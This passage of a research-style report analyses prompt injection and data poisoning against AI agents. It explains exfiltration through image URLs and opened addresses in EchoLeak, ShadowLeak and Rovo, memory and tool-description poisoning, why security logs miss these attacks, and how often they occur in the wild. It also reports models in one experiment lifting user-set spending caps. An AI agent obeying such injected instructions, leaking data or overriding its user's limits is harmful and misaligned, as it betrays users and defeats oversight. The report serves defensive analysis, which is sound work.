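The developers who train models to resist injection don't promise a complete solution either. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, reports that training has made Google's Gemini much better at disregarding injected commands, but says the problem can't be solved once and then left alone. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares injection to the social engineering that con artists use on people. It describes a 2025 attack, written as a routine office email, that worked in half of OpenAI's tests. Companies cap the refunds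 a customer service worker can give because they expect that someone will eventually fool the worker, and OpenAI recommends limiting agents in a similar way.

The two camps therefore disagree less than they seem to. David C accepts that training can reduce the risk, and the developers accept that some risk will remain. Training has not produced a guarantee that holds for every possible input, like the one a parameterised query gives.

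### The lethal trifecta

The harm an injection can do depends on what the agent has access to. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The attacker puts an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent follows it, reading the private data and sending it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this kind of theft.

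An agent can send data out without an email tool, so its ability to communicate externally is easy to overlook. If it can load an image from the web, it can put private text in the image's address, and the attacker's server receives that text with the request. A link can also send private text this way if the user clicks it.

One tool can provide all three capabilities. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. The connector let an agent read public issue reports, which anyone can file, read its owner's private code, and propose changes that other people could see. An attacker could file a report with instructions that made the agent copy private material into a public proposal.

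Users can also assemble the combination without noticing. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, encourages users to mix tools from different sources. A tool that reads private files and a tool that fetches web pages may each seem harmless, but an agent with both has all three capabilities. Willison lists more than a dozen products that researchers had attacked, including Microsoft 365 Copilot in the EchoLeak case. The vendors usually responded by blocking the route by which data could leave, but they cannot do that for a set of tools that a user has combined.

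The trifecta describes the conditions for data theft, but some injections can cause harm without all three. The CV screener can cause harm without access to secrets or an outside connection, because the attacker only wants a wrong verdict. Likewise, an agent that reads untrusted text and can delete files is at risk even if it cannot send anything out.

### Injections that outlast a session

The hidden text in a CV can influence a model only while the CV is in its context window. But many applications store text and load it into later prompts. If an attacker's text gets into that store, it can affect sessions in which nobody opens the original document.

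One such store is an agent's memory, a set of notes about its user and earlier tasks. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on memory, models an agent's work as a series of sessions. Before session *t* begins, the software retrieves the context *c*ₜ = ρ(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ), where *M*ₜ₋₁ is the contents of memory after the previous session, *x*ₜ is the user's new request, and ρ is the memory system's method for choosing relevant notes. Suppose the agent reads a poisoned web page in session 3. The page enters that session's record, and the software may save some of it in *M*₃. The model could then receive the attacker's text in session 4 or any later session.

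*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested attacks in which outside content made an assistant save a false memory about its user. The same attack texts could do this to several commercial models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Saving the text can also disguise its origin, so the assistant may later treat a stranger's claim as something its user once said. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* ranks conversation history above tool output, so an instruction might gain authority when an agent copies it from a web page into its records.

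*MemPoison* (2026) explains that some memory systems save only selected facts, so the attacker's text must survive that selection and later match a search. The agent must then act on the text. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack that worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, because a system that removes duplicates would defeat it. However, *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that agents that readily save and retrieve notes do better at long tasks but also give attackers more opportunities. Existing defences against prompt injection covered these attacks only partly.

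Attackers can also target the documents that an application searches. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the application searches a collection, such as a company's manuals, for passages related to the user's question and adds the best matches to the prompt. Someone who can add or edit one document can write a passage that matches questions about a chosen subject. The passage may contain an instruction or a false statement, and it can reach every user who asks about that subject. Answers on other subjects stay normal, much as a backdoored model behaves normally without its trigger, so a tester who asks only about those subjects will notice nothing.

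Attackers can also hide instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads to learn what the tool does and what details to supply. The tool's publisher usually writes this description, and the application adds it to the prompt. A malicious publisher could include an instruction to attach a private file whenever the agent sends email. This could work even if the agent never calls the publisher's tool, because the model has already read the description.

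Ranking instructions by source might make this attack stronger. Guo and colleagues describe the original instruction hierarchy as placing tool definitions in the system message, which ranks highest, and ranking tool results lowest. If an application puts a stranger's tool description in the system message, a model that follows the hierarchy perfectly would rank that description above the user's request.

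These stored injections resemble data poisoning because the attacker can act once, long before the effect appears. Threat analyst David Kasabji says that an assistant may act on a planted memory weeks later, "in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with" (quoted in O'Flaherty, 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*). The two attacks differ in where the influence remains and how someone can remove it.

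| Attack | What holds the influence | Who is exposed | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection in one document | The current context window | The user whose agent reads the document | End the session |
| Poisoned memory | An agent's saved notes | Usually one user | Delete the notes |
| Poisoned retrieval database | A shared collection of documents | Anyone whose question retrieves the passage | Delete the document and any indexed copies |
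| Poisoned tool description | The tool's description | Anyone who connects the tool | Disconnect the tool |
| Data poisoning | The model's weights | Anyone who uses a copy of the model | Train the model further, with uncertain results |

Only data poisoning changes the model's weights. If an attacker has poisoned an agent's memory instead, the same model will behave normally with an empty memory, so testing the model alone will find nothing wrong. People can also read and delete the attacker's text in the memory, whereas deleting poisoned training documents doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. But an investigator may have to delete more than the original note, because an agent acting on a false memory can save new notes based on it.

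## What do the two attacks leave in ordinary security logs?

Companies usually record activity at several layers: network traffic, the processes on each computer (the endpoints), logins and permissions (identity), and each application's own logs. A SIEM then combines these records. An injection and a backdoor can be compared with a conventional intrusion at each layer.

Suppose a thief tricks an employee into revealing a password, logs in to the company's cloud storage from another country and downloads 3,000 files. This attack uses no malware either, but the login and the downloads both differ from the employee's habits.

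EchoLeak, an indirect prompt injection against Microsoft 365 Copilot, also stole data from an employee's account (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). Copilot can read whatever email and files its user can read. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. Its answer then includes an image whose address contains sensitive text from those documents. The employee's browser loads the image without the employee clicking anything, which sends the text to an approved Microsoft domain, where a Microsoft service passes it on to the attacker's server.

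Suppose a company uses a coding agent with a backdoor, like the ones Hu and colleagues poisoned during pre-training. When a developer's request contains a certain file path, the agent downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server.

The entries below follow from how each attack works and what monitoring products normally record, not from the logs of real victims.

| Layer | Stolen password | Prompt injection (EchoLeak) | Backdoored coding agent |
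|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Nothing on the company's network, because the thief connects directly to the cloud service | A request to an approved Microsoft domain: normal | A download from the attacker's server: abnormal if the company tracks new destinations |
| Endpoint | Nothing on the company's computers | A browser loads an image: normal | The agent runs a program it has just downloaded: abnormal on most computers, less so on a developer's |
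| Identity | A login from a new device and country: abnormal | The employee's existing login: normal | The developer's existing login: normal |
| Application log | Thousands of downloads: abnormal | A question and a list of the files and emails Copilot used: normal unless a classifier flags the email | The agent's commands, if the company records them: the harmful one is visible, but its cause is not |
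| SIEM | The login and downloads together: a likely alert | Only normal-looking records to combine: an alert is unlikely | A possible alert about the download, but no record of the poisoned training data |

A stolen password can therefore leave as little evidence on a company's own network and computers as an injection does. The thief's login reveals the theft. EchoLeak involved no such login because Copilot, a confused deputy, acted within the real employee's session.

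### EchoLeak and its audit record

Microsoft had three defences in EchoLeak's path: a classifier that examined incoming text for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser policy that allowed images only from listed domains. The email read like ordinary business correspondence, and the classifier let it through. Ravia (2025) says in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that detecting such an email is inherently difficult, though not impossible. Ravia heads the research group, then part of Aim Security, that discovered the attack.

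The domain list blocked the simplest version of the theft because the browser refused to load an image from an unknown domain. The researchers succeeded only when they found a service on the list that would forward the request. A company's own network monitoring would have had the same weakness if it treated Microsoft's domains as safe, which most companies that use Microsoft 365 have to do. Software that decrypted and stored the full address of every request could have recorded the stolen text, but someone would still have needed a reason to examine one image request among thousands.

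Copilot's log contains more useful evidence. According to Microsoft, each interaction produces an audit record of the user, the time, the application, and the files and emails that Copilot accessed to write its answer. For each file or email, the record can include a sensitivity label and a field showing whether Microsoft's software detected an injected instruction in it. Another field marks suspected jailbreak attempts in the user's own messages.

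In an attack like EchoLeak, such a record would list the attacker's email beside the internal documents. Its injection field would probably be negative, because the email had already passed the classifier. An investigator who knew about the attack could search for that email. But a rule that flagged every answer based on both outside mail and internal files would produce constant false alarms, because employees create similar records every day when they ask Copilot to summarise the morning's mail.

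The most revealing evidence is the text that Copilot read and wrote. Microsoft published a guide to investigating Copilot in June 2026, and TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* reports that the audit logs do not store full prompts and responses. Investigators have to retrieve these through separate tools for legal searches and data security, and Microsoft says one of those tools can display the text. A post on Microsoft's community site lists prompt content among the data that can flow to its other security products, if the customer has enabled the connection. The data a SIEM rule can search may therefore depend on which products a customer has and how it has set them up.

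Application logs can also be incomplete. Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures* describes a flaw, since fixed, that let users get information from files through Copilot without leaving a record in the audit log. Datadog Security Labs found in September 2025 that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, did not log four kinds of administrative change that it was supposed to log. Microsoft fixed all four by October, but Copilot Studio later stopped logging two of them consistently.

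Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, or high. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the vulnerability, shows why the scores differ. Microsoft judged that the flaw affected systems beyond the vulnerable component and let an attacker alter some data, while the database's analysts judged that it did neither. Both judged that an attacker would need no special access and no action by the victim.

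Aim Security privately reported the attack to Microsoft in early 2025. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory on June 11. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack before the fix.

Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real victim. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded no exploitation in its entry of June 14, 2025, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Ravia does not explain how Microsoft established this, but Microsoft ran both the assistant and the service that forwarded the request, so it could check far more than any customer could.

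### ShadowLeak: data leaving from the provider's servers

In EchoLeak, the stolen text left through the employee's browser. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes an attack in which the data does not pass through the user's browser. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that spends up to half an hour gathering information for a report and can connect to a user's Gmail account. The researchers sent an email with hidden instructions to a test mailbox. When the user asked for research on the day's messages, the agent found an employee's name and address in another email and sent them to the attacker's server by opening a URL that contained them.

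The agent made the request from OpenAI's servers, so the user's computer never contacted the attacker. Software on that computer had no suspicious connection to record, and neither did the company's web gateway, which inspects traffic between employees and the internet. Radware (2025) said the attack left no visible signs of compromise on the network or endpoint. The researchers reported the attack to OpenAI on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August. Radware has confirmed that the attack no longer works, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack*.

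Radware's claim is correct for the equipment it names, but evidence existed elsewhere. The attacker's email was in the mailbox, the mail provider could record that a connected application had read the messages, and OpenAI could record every address its agent opened. The mail provider's records would look routine because the user had connected ChatGPT to the mailbox and asked it to read the mail. The address the agent opened was unusual, but only OpenAI could have noticed that. Radware also found that ChatGPT restricted the domains from which it would display images, but found no comparable limit on the addresses Deep Research could open.

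The company whose data is at risk therefore depends on what its AI provider records and is willing to share. Microsoft sells audit logs for other companies' AI applications and keeps them for 180 days, but customers must turn them on. These logs cover users' interactions with an application and may not include requests that an agent makes from its provider's servers. In a comparison of Copilot with its competitors, Microsoft also warns that connectors create new ways for data to leave a company's systems. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this warning, but connectors do make data-loss prevention harder, because once a company has approved one, sending internal documents to an AI provider is normal activity.

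Similar flaws have appeared since. *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes a 2026 attack on Rovo, Atlassian's agent for working with a company's task lists and internal documents. A file containing hidden instructions made Rovo add private data to a web address and open it. This worked even when the organisation had turned off web search, because that setting did not remove the tool that opened addresses. A user who later returned to the chat saw the agent's suggestions but no evidence of the theft. PromptArmor said that Rovo was still vulnerable more than two months after the company reported the flaw to Atlassian. Radware has also demonstrated ZombieAgent, a successor to ShadowLeak, and SecurityBrief reports that all of its malicious activity again took place within OpenAI's systems.

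### Why a backdoor's cause is missing from the logs

In both prompt injections, some company had records of the attack as it happened. In data poisoning, the key step might be an edit to a public web page, made months or years before anyone triggers the backdoor. A company that later downloads the model has no logs from that website or from the computers that trained the model. The model's developer may have a record of collecting the page, but it will look like the records of millions of other pages.

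The person who triggers a backdoor may not be the person who planted it. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that someone else might discover the trigger and use it long after the model's release. If the trigger is as ordinary as a file path, an employee could also set off the backdoor by accident, and the logs would then identify that employee's account.

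Even a complete record of the harmful action may not reveal its cause. Matsuoka explains that several kinds of attack can produce the same tool calls but require different forensic evidence. Suppose an agent's log shows that it deleted a folder of source code without being asked. The cause could be a poisoned model, a false memory, a malicious tool description or instructions injected through an email that morning. A wrong diagnosis would leave the real cause in place, so an investigator has to examine the model's weights and origin, the agent's saved notes, its configuration and everything it read.

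Copilot's audit record can include the name and version of the model that wrote each answer, which would let an investigator compare an agent's behaviour before and after the company changed models. But the first harmful action may come long after the change. If the company keeps records for only 180 days, the record of the change may be gone by then.

How visible the effects are depends on what the model can do. The coding agent in the table downloads and runs a program, which is the kind of event EDR is designed to record, and the program may match a known malware signature. A model backdoored to suggest insecure code leaves nothing unusual at any layer, because when a developer accepts the suggestion, the log records an ordinary edit. The first abnormal event may come when somebody exploits the resulting flaw, and that will look like a conventional intrusion into badly written software.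 Matsuoka notes that a model running on an isolated computer cannot send data to anyone by itself, whatever its weights contain.

Staff may also notice odd behaviour without treating it as a possible attack. IBM says companies almost always regard unexpected model behaviour as an engineering problem. Data scientists retune the model, other engineers check the systems that supply its data, and nobody tells the security team. IBM gives no figures on how often this happens, but it is plausible where engineering and security are separate teams. Evidence of poisoning would then be in engineering records that security analysts never examine.

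### Does a log necessarily contain too little?

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) argues more generally that logs are a poor place to detect attacks on agents. SIEM products were designed for events that can be observed only after they happen, such as a failed login, a file write or a new process. With an agent, the text it receives often already contains the attacker's plan, for example as a request to summarise a configuration file and send the summary to an outside address.

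Azarafrooz describes the attack as a chain. The attacker's goal *G* determines a prompt *P*, the prompt leads to execution *E* by the model and its tools, and the execution produces a log *L*:

*G* → *P* → *E* → *L*

This is a Markov chain, which means that each step depends on earlier ones only through the step immediately before it. The argument then uses mutual information, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), which measures in bits how much knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. A theorem called the data processing inequality shows that information about the start of such a chain can only stay the same or decrease along the way:

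*I*(*G*; *P*) ≥ *I*(*G*; *E*) ≥ *I*(*G*; *L*)

The log therefore cannot contain more information about the attacker's goal than the prompt does, and Azarafrooz argues that in practice it contains less. If the model refuses an injected instruction, or lacks permission to carry it out, the attempt may produce no event to log. By the time a SIEM query finds a match, the agent has already acted.

The inequality sets only an upper limit, and a log with less information than that limit may still contain enough to detect an attack. Suppose half of an agent's tasks involve attacks, so knowing whether a given task is an attack gives one bit of information. Suppose also that the prompt always reveals this, and that the log records only the domains the agent contacts.

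If an unfamiliar domain appears in 90% of attacks and 10% of harmless tasks, the log contains about 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to tell attacks from harmless tasks. Although almost half of the information is lost, a simple rule that flags unfamiliar domains would still detect 90% of the attacks, with a false-positive rate of 10%. The log would contain the full bit if unfamiliar domains appeared in every attack and no harmless task, and no information if attackers always used the same approved domains as everyone else, as in EchoLeak. The inequality holds in all three cases, so we cannot use it to determine which one describes a real system.

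Companies can also log full prompts, and those logs contain at least as much information about the goal as the prompts themselves. Azarafrooz acknowledges that companies often send prompts and tool calls to a SIEM, but elsewhere says that a system that examines prompts is no longer a SIEM. The argument against logs therefore applies only to those that omit prompts, and it supports keeping and inspecting prompts.

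The chain also assumes that an attacker influences the execution only through the prompt, which is not always true. In Rehberger's attack on Claude Code, the agent ran the attacker's code although none of the text it read contained a harmful instruction. Endpoint software can examine the code, which can contain evidence of the attacker's goal that is missing from the text.

Backdoors violate the assumption more completely. The attacker's goal enters through the training data, and an innocent user may write the prompt. With the poisoned coding agent, the prompt contains an ordinary file path, and the first sign of the attack is the command the agent runs. A log of commands would then contain more information about the attacker's goal than the prompt. Azarafrooz's argument is about attacks that arrive in prompts and does not extend to data poisoning.

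Mutual information also does not measure how easily a detector can use the information it receives. The EchoLeak email contained the attacker's instructions in full, and Microsoft's classifier still missed them. In Azarafrooz's own tests, a model that received every prompt detected fewer attacks than one that received a small selection. It may be easier to write a reliable rule for a log entry than for a prompt, even if the log entry contains less information.

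### What conventional tools can catch

Companies that sell AI security products often claim that conventional tools miss these attacks. IBM's article makes the claim in a typical form: "The logs look normal. Access is authorized." It says that attackers can degrade a model's decisions without causing a single alert that a security team would recognise. Microsoft (2026) takes almost the opposite view when introducing its investigation guide, writing that signs of injection attempts and unexpected data access "are observable" but need to be pieced together into a coherent account. Each company has a commercial interest in its own claim, since IBM sells services for updating security operations and Microsoft sells the products that produce the records.

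A SIEM can help to detect some attacks on AI systems, including several listed in IBM's own article, so the claim of blindness is too strong. One example is tampering with stored data or models. Someone who breaks into a company's storage to alter its fine-tuning data has to log in and change files, and conventional tools record both. IBM also lists unauthorised retraining and model files that fail an integrity check. It says a shift in the sources or labels of the training data is a weak sign alone but more useful in combination with others. These checks cover only poisoned data that enters through systems the company monitors, not text that an attacker plants on public web pages.

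Monitoring can also catch requests to unusual destinations. If a company let its agents contact only a short list of domains, it would block the poisoned coding agent's download and have a record of the blocked request. EchoLeak shows that an approved domain can forward data elsewhere, so a short list is safer than a long one but not completely safe. No one had approved ShadowLeak's destination, but the company had no control over the route to it.

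An injection may expose passwords or access keys, and the attacker's next steps may then be conventional. A later login with those credentials could look as abnormal as the password thief's. TechInformed reports that Microsoft's guide covers alerts for credentials that appear in a model's response. The guide advises investigators to check whether anyone listed access keys or changed a deployment within an hour of such an alert, since either could mean the attacker is already using the stolen credentials. It recommends replacing exposed credentials even if no such activity follows.

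Counting events is less promising. Microsoft's guide treats more than 50 Copilot events per user in an hour as unusual, but warns that heavy users, automated tasks and testing can exceed this. EchoLeak needed only one ordinary question from the employee, so it would have stayed far below the threshold. The guide also describes the field that marks a suspected jailbreak as a potential signal, not a confirmed attack. Some agents don't require users to log in, so an investigator may be unable to tell who was using the agent when an alert occurred.

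The UK's NCSC recommends monitoring failed tool calls because repeated failures may reveal an attacker who is still experimenting, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. Radware's account of developing ShadowLeak supports this advice. The agent blocked the researchers' first attempts. Later versions got it to try opening the attacker's address, but the requests often failed or went out without the stolen data. After one more change to the instructions, the attack succeeded every time.

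Anyone monitoring those tool calls could have noticed the pattern. But an attacker can run these tests in their own account with the same commercial agent, and the victim's log would then contain only the finished attack. Failed calls are more likely to expose an attacker when a company has built its own agent, because an outsider without a copy may have to test on the company's live agent.

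## How often have these attacks been seen outside laboratories?

Victims' logs rarely identify these attacks, so most evidence of real attacks comes from the attackers' own text, found mainly on public web pages and in emails that security companies examine. This text shows what attackers have tried, but rarely whether a model followed the instructions in it.

### Instructions planted on web pages

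In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for injected instructions in Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots each contain 2 to 3 billion pages. Software first looked for phrases common in injections, such as those telling a model to ignore its instructions. Gemini then classified each match by its intent and by whether the text looked out of place on its page. Finally, people reviewed the results.

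The second and third stages were necessary because most pages that matched were harmless. Many were research papers, teaching material or security articles about prompt injection, which quote the phrases attackers use. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, began an article on real injections with a notice to AI agents not to follow the commands quoted in the article. A search for phrases addressed to AI systems could match both the notice and the quoted commands.

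Many of the genuine instructions were pranks, such as one that changed an assistant's tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include useful context, and some businesses wanted assistants to recommend them over competitors. Others tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google classed attempts to steal data or delete a user's files as malicious. It found few attempts at theft, and they did not use the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025. Most of those responsible seemed to be individuals running experiments or playing pranks.

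Detections of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google took this as a sign of growing interest in such attacks, but it did not publish the number of pages used to calculate the percentage. If the number was small, one site that copied an instruction onto many pages could account for much of the rise.

A second study, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), shows how common such copying is. The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases across 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, and added results from two services that scan internet servers. They reviewed all 31,206 matches and confirmed 15,387, about half, as instructions to AI systems. In the Common Crawl data, about 8 of every million pages contained confirmed instructions.

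| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts (websites or servers) |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it write nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restrict the use of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
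| Obtain secrets or a system prompt | 13 | 10 |

Some instructions had more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total. Site operators wrote about 80% of the instructions, and two-thirds of the pages that the researchers could check already contained one a year earlier. The typical case was therefore a site owner trying to obstruct or expose automated visitors, rather than a criminal trying to steal through someone's agent.

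54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint also found templates shared across websites and thought they suggested organised tools. But site owners with harmless aims also copy each other's wording, so a shared template is weak evidence of an organised attack.

About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that browsers do not display, such as metadata, code comments and the headers that a server sends before the page. The share that readers could not see rises to 87% when it includes text that designers had hidden through its colour, size or position. Hidden text is not proof of bad intent, because a copyright notice addressed to crawlers, for example, does not need to appear on the screen.

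To test whether models would follow injected instructions, Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, making 5,200 trials. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 trials (1.6%). Small models reading plain text followed it most often, in 8% of trials. Closed commercial models did so in 5 of 800 trials. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

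Across all the models, the rate fell from 3.9% for plain text to 1.1% for the page's HTML code and 0.2% for the server's complete response. The researchers suggest that the code helps a model to recognise that an instruction was hidden, whereas plain text makes it look like any other sentence. But the rates for the longer formats were low partly because some trials failed. In about a quarter of trials with complete responses, the model produced no usable summary, because the page was too long for some models' context windows.

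These trials measured the effect of the instructions people had actually planted, many of which asked only for nonsense. The models had no tools and only had to write a summary. An attacker who tests an instruction against a particular agent may succeed much more often, as Rehberger did against Claude Code.

### Attempts against particular targets

Reports from the second half of 2026 describe attackers with clearer criminal aims. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July, describes a fake documentation site for programming software. Hidden text and metadata told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. The attacker had ten code repositories that linked to similar sites. A second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and instructed models to rank the fake site first.

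Zscaler tested the payment scam on its own agent, which had no spending limit and no real money. Of the 26 models tested, 4 paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments, but they were larger than the amounts the scam requested, so they may have come from earlier frauds. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors. There is therefore good evidence that someone tried to defraud agents, but not that any victim's agent paid.

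Other attackers have added injections to ordinary email fraud. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes messages that the email-security company Sublime Security observed on October 22. They contained fake invoices for about $88,000, usually addressed to a company's financial controller, and an instruction for email agents written in invisible characters. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a similar campaign that another security company, Barracuda, found. The email carried a malicious attachment for the human reader and a hidden instruction that could make an AI assistant describe the message as urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

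Invisible characters alone do not prove that an email contains a prompt injection. Senders can also use them to hide suspicious words from ordinary email filters, and may not be trying to influence an AI assistant (Microsoft, 2026).

Attackers who target an AI system through email may usually be trying to fool the security filter. Scholten and Filar (2026) report in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections Sublime Security has seen in real email try to make security tools judge a message harmless. This may be because fraudulent messages often have to get past a filter, while only some recipients use an agent that reads their mail. Unit 42 found a similar case on the web, a scam page with hidden text meant to persuade an AI system to approve it as an advertisement.

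Criminals can also buy prompt injection tools. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, describes tools sold by subscription on closed forums, starting at about $150 a month. They produce emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages that contain injected instructions. An invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before the victim accepts it, so an agent that summarises the calendar might read it without anyone opening it.

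The advertisements show that sellers expect customers, but not that the tools work. Proofpoint doubts whether an agent would process the text that one tool hides in a PDF. It also says that most reporting on prompt injection still comes from research rather than real attacks. It suspects that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people works so well.

### Demonstrations and a confirmed theft

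Researchers have repeatedly shown that more serious attacks are possible. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test in which they sent a bank customer €0.02 with an injected instruction in the payment description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant could deliver a personalised phishing message. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. In *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds*, PYMNTS (2026) reports an experiment by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten leading models bypassed rules set by the user and lifted spending caps. These demonstrations are not evidence that criminals have used the same methods.

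In May 2026, an X user stole cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot that answers users on the social network. An automated trading service called Bankrbot could move the wallet's funds. The attacker sent Grok a message in Morse code, and Grok decoded it and published a reply containing a command for Bankrbot, which carried it out. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* notes that the attacker did not need the wallet's private key. TodayOnChain's *How one trader used morse code to trick Grok* puts the stolen tokens' value at about $155,000 to $200,000, most of which was reportedly returned.

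This was another case of a confused deputy. Bankrbot treated Grok's text as authorisation from the wallet's owner, although a stranger had determined what Grok wrote. The theft was unusually easy to observe because both the conversation and the blockchain transfer were public. An agent that leaked a private document would not leave such a public record.

### Has anyone poisoned a production model?

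Some campaigners openly say they want to poison AI models. Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, tries to get AI companies' web crawlers to collect damaging training data. Futurism reports an anonymous source's claim that the project's members work for major US AI companies, and says the project could "in theory" cause serious damage if it operated on a large enough scale. Nobody has published evidence that it has changed a model that a company offers to users.

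Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai post invented news for AI systems to collect. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that the group gained 46,000 followers after it was created in January. One invented story was that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026, and for a time DuckDuckGo's AI search feature repeated this as fact.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* says that DuckDuckGo's AI answer cited a fabricated news article, and that DuckDuckGo described its search feature as "deliberately tricked" before correcting the result. This suggests that the language model found the false story through a live search and put it in its answer. Such an attack manipulates retrieved text, like a poisoned document in a company's RAG collection, and needs no change to the model's weights. AdNews, however, says that the model absorbed the story, and OECD's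 *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, calls the incident data poisoning.

Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who invented a ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs and published it on a personal website. Leading chatbots repeated the ranking within 24 hours. Despite Schneier's title, the chatbots are much more likely to have found the page through live search than to have been trained on it, because 24 hours is too short for a developer to collect the page, train a model on it and release the model.

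404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes research in which 13 words on a site such as Reddit were often enough to make an AI agent using live search give a promotional or fraudulent answer. Unlike poisoned training data, this text stops affecting answers once the site removes it or the search company excludes the page.

The same post can influence live search now and enter a training set later. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the group is clearly satirical, so developers may have to filter out its posts themselves. An investigator could check whether a false claim had affected a model's weights by turning off web search and asking the same question of versions trained before and after the claim appeared. If only the later version repeated the claim, that would be better evidence of poisoning than any search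 result.

None of these cases shows that an attacker successfully poisoned a production model. But the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has done so, because a backdoored model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger. Prompt injection has led to at least one confirmed theft, while the public evidence that poisoning can succeed against production models still comes from experiments.

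### Why counts mislead in both directions

Counts of real attacks are too low because they include only the attacks somebody has recognised. Both web studies began with lists of known phrases, so they could miss unusual wording. Khodayari and colleagues say their study may also have missed instructions in other languages. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, and neither study could examine private email or documents. Victims may also not notice a successful theft. Microsoft reported checking its own servers for victims after EchoLeak, but few other providers have reported doing the same.

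Counts can also be too high, because they include planted text that no agent obeyed or even read. Zscaler's payments took place in a test environment, but OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), another AI-generated entry, says the campaigns resulted in "financial losses". A count that included such entries would record a demonstration as a real loss.

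The total also depends on what researchers count. Khodayari and colleagues' results could be reported as 15,387 instructions, 11,722 pages, 2,042 hosts or 363 templates. One template, an instruction for the model to repeat a fixed piece of text forever, appears on 1,018 of those hosts. If a single person or software package put it there, that one source accounts for about half of the affected hosts.

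Companies' figures are hard to combine because companies use terms differently. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls an email injection "direct" if it targets an agent and "indirect" if it targets a security filter, but both are indirect under the more common definition.

How often attacks succeed depends on how many instructions are planted, how many agents read each one, how many obey and what those agents can do. Even a perfect count of planted instructions would measure only the first of these. For example, a web scan counts a malicious page once whether no agents read it or 1,000 do. If 0.6% of those 1,000 agents obey, the page affects six of them.

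## Can poisoning be found before a model is put to use?

A developer can look for poisoning in the training data, in the finished model's answers or in its weights. A company that downloads somebody else's model often has no access to the training data, so it can only examine the model.

### Inspecting the training data

A provenance record lists where each document came from, when the developer collected it and what has happened to it since. If the record includes a hash of each file, like those that dataset maintainers adopted after Carlini and colleagues' warning, the developer can also check whether anyone has altered the file. But the record can't show that the file was harmless to begin with. If an attacker posts a comment on a respectable website before the crawler visits, the record will correctly list that site as the source. Provenance becomes more useful once somebody has found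 a poisoned document, because the developer can then search for others from the same source and work out which models were trained on them.

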